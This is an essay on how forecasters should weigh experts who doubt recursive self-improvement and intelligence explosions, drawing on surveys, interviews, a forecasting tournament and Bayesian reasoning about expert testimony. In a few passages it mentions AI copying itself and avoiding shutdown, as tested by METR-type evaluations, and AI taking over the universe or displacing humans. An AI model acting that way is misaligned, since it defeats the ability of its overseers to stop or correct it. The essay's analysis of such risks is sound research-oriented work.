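# How forecasters should weigh experts who doubt recursive self-improvement

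## What do experts who doubt recursive self-improvement deny?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. If the process keeps accelerating until the systems far exceed human ability, within a few years or less, the outcome is usually called an intelligence explosion. For about half a century, both ideas were discussed mostly by futurists, philosophers and a few computer scientists. By November 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer could list several start-ups pursuing self-improving AI, including one named Recursive (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026), and the largest AI companies now discuss the subject openly.

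People who know the technology equally well disagree about where recursive self-improvement leads. Some think the process has begun, while others think it will never run away, or not for a long time. The doubters do not all doubt the same thing, so a forecaster (here, anyone who has to put a probability on the matter) cannot weigh their views without first knowing what each of them doubts.

Experts who doubt recursive self-improvement are answering an argument that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably"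 follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, which Good left implicit. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its predecessor at building machines.

Good's premises support the conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine, if one existed, could outdo human designers. They do not justify the word "unquestionably", because they do not fix how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the second machine scores 10 points higher than the first on some ability scale, the third scores 5 points higher than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. If the gains were instead 10, 20, 40 and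 so on, with short intervals between them, there would be an explosion. Both series are consistent with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### The four claims

Good's argument therefore runs together several things that can be true or false separately. It helps to number them, with an example of each.

1. *AI speeds up AI research.* A researcher who used to spend two days coding an experiment gets working code from a model in an hour, and so runs more experiments in a month.
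2. *AI can do all of it without people.* A company instructs a system to build a better successor. The system chooses the experiments, runs them, judges the results and trains the new model, and nobody steers.
3. *The feedback then sustains itself.* The successor improves on its own design by at least as large a percentage, in no more time, and so does the system after that. The gains do not dwindle as the easy improvements run out.
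4. *It runs long and fast enough to be an intelligence explosion.* A system that matches a good research team gives way, a year or two later, to systems that no body of human experts can match or even follow.

There are many examples of Claim 1. Ord mentions an AI system that found a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks. He also mentions the use of AI to write code for new AI systems.

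Claim 2 requires an AI to build a system more capable than itself, so an AI that builds a weaker one without human help is not evidence for it. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a commercial AI to train from scratch as large a language model as its environment allowed. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) The AI did this from one general prompt, with no further help from him. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that trained it, which did not surprise Conitzer, since an ordinary user gets little computing power.

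The gap between claims 3 and 4 is larger than it looks. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of Good and his successors, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350. Either case would satisfy claim 3, but neither would be an explosion in the sense used here. Proponents have often meant something much faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "fast takeoff" as one that takes minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of weeks or less. Someone who rejects Bostrom's version may well accept a takeoff that lasts three years.

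Claim 4 depends on claim 3, and claim 3 on claim 2, so nobody can consistently give claim 4 a higher probability than claim 3, or claim 3 a higher one than claim 2. One of these dependencies may not hold strictly, because progress might conceivably feed on itself while people still did some of the work. Whoever writes a forecasting question has to stipulate whether that counts.

Each claim also needs a date. A probability for "AI can do all of AI research without people" can't be scored until someone adds a deadline, such as "by the end of 2030". Good did give a date for his machine. The website Superintelligence Record quotes his judgment that one would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. The miss counts against Good's sense of timing but doesn't affect his reasoning about what such a machine could do. Likewise, if a skeptic's "not before 2025" turns out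 wrong, any argument behind it still needs to be assessed separately.

### Who denies which claim

The best-known dispute on the subject took place in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities. In Hanson's summary, they agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

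Hanson extrapolated from the long-run history of growth to another transition, which would take a few years at most and leave growth with a doubling time of a week to a month. He put the probability that the historical pattern would break down at between a quarter and a half. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011) records the motion when the two debated again in 2011, which was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. This motion assumes an intelligence explosion and concerns how much its first movers would control. Hanson's "less than 1%" therefore applies to a much narrower claim than claim 4, and a forecaster who recorded it as his probability of an intelligence explosion would misreport him.

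A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim. *Odds* express the same thing as the ratio of the probability for the claim to the probability against it, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose someone with a credence of 1% meets evidence that is eleven times as probable if the claim is true. Their odds of 1 to 99 become 11 to 99, which is 1 to 9, or 10%. One strong piece of evidence like this, or three that each slightly more than double the odds, would raise a credence from Hanson's upper bound of 1% to Yudkowsky's lower bound of 10%.

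The same arithmetic shows why "impossible" and "implausible" are different judgments. Someone who literally means that a claim is impossible gives it a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. "Implausible" means a low probability that evidence can raise. According to Gizmodo, Good gave a small positive probability even to the existence of God, in whom he had not believed, so that he could learn from any new data. "Not soon" is a judgment about dates. A person may give claim 4 a probability of 1% by 2030 and 80% by 2100, accept every step of Good's reasoning, and still sound like a skeptic in an interview about the next few years.

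François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the strongest of these words in the title of his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He rejected a scenario in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems starts to design better AIs and overtakes human intelligence by orders of magnitude in a short time. Yudkowsky quotes this scenario in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilization and AI advance, but at a linear pace. Linear growth shrinks in percentage terms over time, so he denies claims 3 and 4 but does not dispute claim 1.

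Thorstad denies the same two claims with a different strength. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and directs his doubts at the assumption of sustained, accelerating growth. His reasons give such growth a low prior probability, so its advocates must provide strong evidence before anyone should believe it. He says these reasons do not make it physically impossible. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which suggests a credence closer to zero than the word "implausible" alone would.

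Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts more than either of them. In a September 2026 essay, he reports real progress on claim 1 and expects autonomous self-improvement "to arrive at some point", which is claim 2 without a date. He disagrees with the proponents on claim 3 because he judges, from present data, that the feedback is several times too weak to sustain itself. He doubts that a runaway will follow without a major conceptual breakthrough, but adds that he could be wrong.

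Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, objects at an earlier point and to a particular technology. He said in a lecture at Brown University that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He was blunter in a May 2025 interview, where he said that human-level AI from just scaling up such models is "just not going to happen" (transcribed in Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). That is close to calling this one route impossible. He is milder about AI in general. When someone asked him at a summit in India whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026).

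LeCun presumably denies claim 2 for language models, though this doesn't strictly follow from his remarks, since a system might do all of AI research and still fall short of people at other things. His remarks leave claims 3 and 4 open for the kind of machine he would like to see. A forecaster who believes that the laboratories will soon move beyond language models could accept everything LeCun says about those models without lowering any long-run probability.

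### Doubts about the economy

Some doubts that people count as doubts about recursive self-improvement concern none of the four claims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its economic effects to take decades because firms and institutions adopt new methods slowly. Taken by itself, that view is about what happens outside the laboratory, so someone could hold it and still give a high probability to every step from claim 1 to claim 4.

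Anthropic, which expects a great deal of recursive self-improvement, has made a similar point. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic essay saying that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change how industry produces things or how markets function. On this view, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent AI became. The economist Noah Smith is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and writes on his blog Noahpinion that he is also unsure what one would mean for the economy. He says technologies usually add little until they cross a threshold of usefulness, then raise productivity very quickly for a short while in the places that adopt them. He therefore distrusts any model in which smoothly rising capability produces smoothly rising output.

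The separation is harder to maintain for claim 4. Conitzer says that Anthropic's description cannot fit an outcome in which AI acts in ways people are unable to understand, and may not even fit one in which AI runs robot factories by itself. Someone who thinks claim 4 is likely and imagines such systems needs a further reason to expect the economy to continue as before. Claims 1 to 3 don't raise this problem. A forecaster who hears an expert say that AI will not transform the economy by 2035 learns almost nothing about whether the feedback inside the laboratories will sustain itself.

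### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball distinguished between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Weak recursion* occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball regards this as the historical norm. *Strong recursion* occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened, and even people don't design better brains for their children. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion, and almost none of strong recursion, in AI companies' own disclosures and in a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which the nonprofit METR had published a week before he wrote.

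Ball works at OpenAI, though he says his writing represents only his own views. He uses the distinction to argue against banning the use of AI to improve AI, and OpenAI has an obvious stake in that conclusion. That is a reason to check his reading of the evidence more carefully than his definitions, which are usable whoever wrote them.

Weak recursion is roughly claim 1, and strong recursion is roughly claim 2. Neither amounts to claim 3, because even a system that plans and builds its successor entirely alone might produce gains that shrink with every generation. Ball thinks even weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than anyone has yet seen. His "almost no evidence" is a statement about the present, with no probability attached to 2028 or 2035, and he says people should take the possibility of strong recursion seriously.

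The line between Ball's two categories is also blurry. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. The members realised fairly soon that they had to define the term more clearly. It was uncertain whether it covered a process that merely goes faster while people still perform some steps, or one in which the AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its proposals. The second case does not clearly fit either of Ball's categories. Naam complains that people use the term for everything from a more productive researcher to a machine that bootstraps itself to incomprehensible intelligence. He divides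 it into five types: productivity gains, three degrees of growing autonomy under diminishing returns, and runaway self-improvement.

Because experts use the term differently, two of them can disagree in public while they agree on how likely every event is. Suppose two researchers on a panel in December 2026 would both give these probabilities for the end of 2030: 99% for claim 1, 50% for claim 2, 20% for claim 3 and 5% for claim 4. The moderator asks whether recursive self-improvement has begun. One researcher uses the term very inclusively, as Ord does, so that it covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. She says yes. The other reserves the term for what Ball calls strong recursion, and says there is hardly any sign of it. The audience leaves believing that the experts are split, but no experiment could settle the matter because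 they differ only in how they use the term. The probabilities are invented, and neither Ord nor Ball has endorsed them.

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat different views as the same. Two people who both say "I doubt there will be an intelligence explosion by 2040" may assign it probabilities of 30% and 0.1%, a difference in odds of more than a factor of 400.

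## How common is expert doubt, and does debate reduce it?

Few AI researchers say that recursive self-improvement can never happen, but many more doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Nobody can give exact proportions because the main surveys don't cover the four claims separately and the results depend heavily on which researchers take part.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed account of what researchers think is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.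 Field and colleagues call them leading researchers, though five of the nine academics were PhD students.

Most of the participants already had some interest in the subject. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight from conference workshops on topics like self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers did ask participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

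Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively self-improve, but 16 transcripts contained some skepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Computing power came up most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, followed by data in five.

Field and colleagues report that 16 of 25 participants raised a difficulty, but not how strong each doubt was. One company researcher who mentioned data saw no other limit to self-improvement. Someone else might have thought that a shortage of computing power would stop the process altogether. Without reported probabilities, we can't tell how many participants thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The definition they were given described AI that develops better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people, but it set no number of years. Two participants could both have accepted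 it while one imagined three years and the other thirty.

Opinion on the route to automated AI research divided roughly by employer. Most researchers at frontier companies thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. The former company researchers had mixed views. There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company scientist expected self-improvement to emerge gradually rather than suddenly start working one day.

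The division is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing seven people with nine. The first author alone devised the categories, an AI model sorted the participants into them for the study's charts, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked much larger samples a more specific question. It asked respondents to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents then said how likely they thought this argument was to be "broadly correct". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports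 that the median answer was in the 41–60% bracket in all three rounds, held in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents in total, took place in October, seven months after the release of GPT-4, so even the latest answers reflect opinion about a much earlier generation of AI.

The question behind that median assumes most of claim 2, so it would be wrong to record the result as "AI researchers give an intelligence explosion about a 50% chance". For example, a respondent might give a 50% probability to AI doing nearly all research and development by 2040, and a 50% probability that the argument is right if that happens. Even if she reads "could" as "would", her probability that this route leads to such an acceleration by 2045 is 25%.

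The question also concerns technological progress in general, so someone who accepts claim 4 but expects the rest of the economy to change slowly could reasonably call the argument unlikely. Conversely, a tenfold acceleration might fall well short of producing systems that no human expert can follow.

AI Impacts held a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the dates by which respondents thought it 50% likely that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Between 2016 and 2023, the date became 14 years earlier, while the median answer on the explosion argument stayed in the same bracket. That bracket is twenty points wide, so the median could have moved within it.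 Still, many researchers seem to have brought their dates forward without becoming much more confident that the feedback would run away.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than several years of progress does. When the same survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. A median from a single wording therefore deserves little trust, whichever side it favours.

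Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement by name in an online survey of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, 26.2% said it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Only three people (2.9%) said "never". The survey's definition covered a system that contributes to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Respondents could read this as either claim 1 or something close to claim 2, which probably explains some of the spread in their answers.

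The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel that policymakers are more likely to hear about. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and influential policy experts. The 2026 review of forecasting methods reports that the median panelist expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". In October 2026, Portfolio reported that the median panelist expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. These answers bear mainly on the economy and provide little evidence on claims 3 and 4.

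The panel's survey also covered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the answers are easy to misread. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, noticed that panelists had to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would enter 20% for rapid progress even though her own probability for it is close to zero.

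### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of public disagreement about AI's risks in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's remarks about those risks into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, looked for premises that could not both be true, and asked which of those conflicts would disappear if another were settled. The conflicts that would remain are the *roots* of a disagreement.

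In the debate on whether AI threatens human existence, 40.1% of the roots were claims about cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were present facts, and 11.1% were values. Present facts were more common among the premises in the arguments, making up 38.6% of them. The speakers mostly agreed about what AI could do at the time and that extinction would be bad, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

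Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The two disagreed about how quickly AI would pass human ability. LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it. Yampolskiy expected systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he stressed that there would be no second attempt after an existential mistake. One root of their dispute was whether capability would grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of their other disagreements followed from this question. Across the whole debate, ten optimistic speakers relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

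If these results are right, a forecaster can often trace a disagreement about takeoff to a single premise about speed. But the study covers only what one podcast host's guests chose to tell him, and three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the models had to supply. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was reliable. Their check did not cover the later comparison of arguments, which produced the percentages.

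Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can shift disagreements over forecasts and research can narrow disagreements over causes. If so, we might hope that well-informed people would move closer together after spending enough time considering each other's premises.

### Whether argument closes the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested this hope on a related subject. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) made forecasts about threats to humanity, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Large differences between the two groups remained. In April and May 2023 the Institute therefore ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration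 on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes what happened.

Of the 22 participants, 11 were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of these skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The other 11 participants were experts who were concerned about such a catastrophe and were referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

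The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the skeptics', so a skeptic at 0.12% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

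Misunderstanding does not explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

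The Institute's worked example shows why such numbers are small. A skeptic gives catastrophe a probability of 1% and thinks a certain crux is 20% likely to come true. If it does, her estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it does not, it will fall to 0.41%. The crux coming true would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below 25%, and she thinks that outcome is unlikely. Questions likely to bring the two sides together are hard to find, because if the two sides had known of one, they would already have disagreed less.

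These results concern catastrophe, so the skeptics' 0.12% is not a probability of recursive self-improvement. A person can expect an intelligence explosion to go well, or expect a catastrophe from AI that never improves itself. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group.

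The two groups disagreed widely about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. When the Institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Part of this gap may reflect disagreement about claim 4, since the skeptics apparently did not expect AI that outperforms people to get far ahead of them quickly. But the question is an imperfect measure of that disagreement. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a comment that it is unclear whether the question covers a world in which people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. The Institute listed the skeptics' long interval between powerful AI and displacement as a topic for further research.

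Two other findings probably carry over to recursive self-improvement. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and the case for an intelligence explosion is such an argument. Explaining Good's reasoning again will probably not persuade a skeptic of this kind. According to the Institute, the skeptics said they would respond to real-world demonstrations.

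Recursive self-improvement may be an easier subject here than a catastrophe by 2100, because claims 1 and 2 should produce many intermediate results and a catastrophe offers few. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 22 of 25 transcripts discuss milestones or evidence that would change the participant's view. One professor's milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. A PhD student wanted an AI to propose a new training method and show it works on a large model. A researcher at a large technology company, who doubted the explosion scenario, would take it more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on. None of these would establish claim 4, but a forecaster can check them within a few years and then ask the same people whether they have changed their minds.

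### Who gets counted

The organisers of the surveys and interviews had to choose whom to invite, and most of those invited did not answer. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Suppose half of those who reply to a survey with a 10% response rate hold some view. The share among everyone invited could then be as low as 5%, if all the nonrespondents reject the view, or as high as 95%, if they all hold it. The actual error is probably much smaller. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is evidence against a bias towards one region or career stage, but people who find an intelligence explosion absurd may still be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire about it.

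Who is invited may matter more. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at six leading AI research venues. Frontier companies publish less and less there, so their researchers are probably under-represented. If those researchers expect more from automated research than academics do, as the interviews suggest, the survey understates how common that view is. The interview study gives company researchers more weight, since 11 of its 25 participants worked or had worked at a frontier company. There is no agreed list of experts on recursive self-improvement that would show which mix is right.

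The difference between companies and universities could come from selection. Imagine 1,000 young researchers who all have the same information, half of whom expect an intelligence explosion. Suppose 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters take jobs at frontier companies. The companies then employ 200 believers and 50 doubters, so 80% of their researchers expect an explosion, compared with 40% of those outside. Nobody in this example has learned anything from the job, so the gap alone is not evidence that working at a company reveals something to people.

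Insiders may nevertheless have learned something. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Others mentioned that "deep believers" tend to move from universities to the companies, and more skeptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too. One said their culture treats criticism as a sign of competence, and another said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could make a person look like a crackpot. Because each participant spoke only once, the interviews can't show how far their views come from evidence, selection or incentives. A better test would ask people for probabilities before they joined a company and again two years later.

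Staff departures also complicate the count, since the share of believers at a company rises when doubters leave and falls when believers leave because the work frightens them. The interviews included only four former company researchers, too few to show which happens more often.

News coverage also distorts the picture, because an expert's public change of mind makes a better headline than an unchanged view. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026), for example, reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A forecaster who counts such stories will overestimate how many experts have changed their minds.

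Colleagues also influence one another. Interview participants generally said that people around them held similar views, and in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Ten doubters in one department, or ten believers in one company, may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent judgments.

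## How much should an expert's doubt count before the reasons are known?

A forecaster often learns from a headline or survey result that an expert doubts an intelligence explosion before she learns why. She should still lower her credence in one, because people who know a subject usually reject false claims about it more often than true ones. How far she should lower it depends on how much more often they reject the false ones.

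Suppose a forecaster gives claim 3, that the feedback sustains itself, a credence of 50%, and then hears that an expert rejects it. She judges that he would reject it with probability 0.6 if it were false and 0.3 if it were true. (Numbers here and in later examples are invented unless they come from a named source.) His doubt has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 divided by 0.6, or one half, so her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2 and her credence falls to 33%.

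If the expert had accepted the claim, that would have been evidence too. On the same assumptions, he accepts it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and would raise the forecaster's credence from 50% to 64%. Leaving out experts who accept the claim can make her credence much too low. Suppose five experts of this kind reach their views independently, and three reject the claim while two accept it. If she hears all five answers, her credence falls from 50% to 28%. If she hears only from the three who reject it, her credence falls to 11%.

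An expert's temperament also matters. A scientist might reject nearly every bold claim, with probability 0.99 if the claim is false and 0.90 if it is true. His doubt should lower a forecaster's probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 48%. But he is ten times as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so his acceptance should raise her probability from 50% to 91%. Conversely, if an enthusiast would announce in almost any circumstances that recursive self-improvement has begun, his announcement is weak evidence, but she should pay attention if he ever withdraws it.

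The figures of 0.6 and 0.3 would ideally come from the expert's record on similar questions. Nobody has a record on claim 3 itself, so the forecaster should try a range of values. With 0.5 and 0.4, one doubt lowers her credence from 50% to 44%, and with 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 10%. She can rule out the second pair for most disputed questions, because if experts were that reliable, about nine in ten of them would be on the same side. AI Impacts found far less agreement than that when it asked about an explosive acceleration.

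### Five doubters and one argument

If a forecaster starts at 50% and each independent doubt halves the odds, then five experts who independently reject the claim lower the odds to 1 to 32, and her credence to about 3%. But if four of the five are repeating an argument they read in the first one's essay, her credence should fall only to about 33%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved this for the general case. Take two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. Here H is the skeptics' hypothesis, that claim 3 is false. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is the product of two fractions:

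P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

multiplied by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

With the numbers above, the first fraction is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second fraction is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, it is 1/1, and Y adds nothing. The fraction is still 1 if Y adopts X's opinions only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

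Y can earn a larger fraction in two ways. He can reach H independently, as when an economist and a chip designer each doubt claim 3 because of evidence they haven't shared with each other. Or he can hear X's argument, try hard to refute it, and fail. In a survey, people who have tested an argument this way look the same as people who have only repeated it, so there is good reason to ask respondents how they reached their views.

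Most experts' doubts partly reflect their own judgment and partly their colleagues' doubts. Suppose each of the four colleagues, knowing of the earlier doubts, also expresses doubt with probability 0.9 if claim 3 is false and 0.85 if it is true. Together, their doubts lower the forecaster's credence from 33% to 28%, whereas four independent doubters would have lowered it to 3%.

Endorsements of a single argument can also lower a forecast only so far, however many there are. If the forecaster would drop to 20% on learning that an argument about scarce computing power was sound, a thousand competent referees might convince her that it is sound. They would not justify going below 20%, because they have vouched only for that argument. What researchers told Field and colleagues about computing power being a constraint is better evidence that the constraint is real than that it would stop the feedback.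 The same limit applies to forecasts raised by fifty employees of an AI company who all extrapolate the same chart.

Goldman thinks a layperson can often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another's work. He also thinks that people in the same field very commonly share influences, even when they haven't directly persuaded one another. He therefore doesn't think a layperson should automatically side with the larger group. For example, he would not advise siding with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

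### What an outsider can find out about rival experts

Counting heads is only one of the methods that Goldman considers. His problem is that of a *novice*, someone who has no opinions in a field, or none that she trusts enough to use in judging the experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify her in believing one expert over another:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
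- the agreement of other experts with either side
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

A novice usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but she can follow a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other never answers any, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman calls this an indirect justification, because the novice infers the expert's competence from the performance, and the truth of the conclusion from the competence. A forecaster who can't tell whether AI research is getting harder can still notice that one side has replied to its opponent's figures and the other has only restated its own. Quick and fluent replies are a much weaker sign of competence, since people can rehearse them.

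In Goldman's view, credentials are another form of agreement. Established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so a field that shares a mistake will pass it on to the people it certifies. A credential also covers only what the certifiers examined. A prize for work on neural networks is good evidence that the winner understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that the winner can predict whether an economy of AI researchers would speed up or slow down.

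Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests can affect conclusions. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs. Either way, an unfavourable conclusion in a company's study is rare enough to deserve notice. Similarly, a forecaster should take notice when a company researcher tells investors that the feedback will die out, or when an academic predicts an explosion among colleagues who might take him for a crackpot, because both are speaking against their own interests.

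An expert's employer can have interests that would bias the expert in opposite directions. Dean Ball's employer, OpenAI, has a stake in avoiding the ban he argues against, but it also gains from excitement about what AI will soon do, so forecasters can't tell just from where he works which way to correct his opinion. When a whole field shares an interest, such as impressing its funders, Goldman expects outsiders to have trouble detecting the bias.

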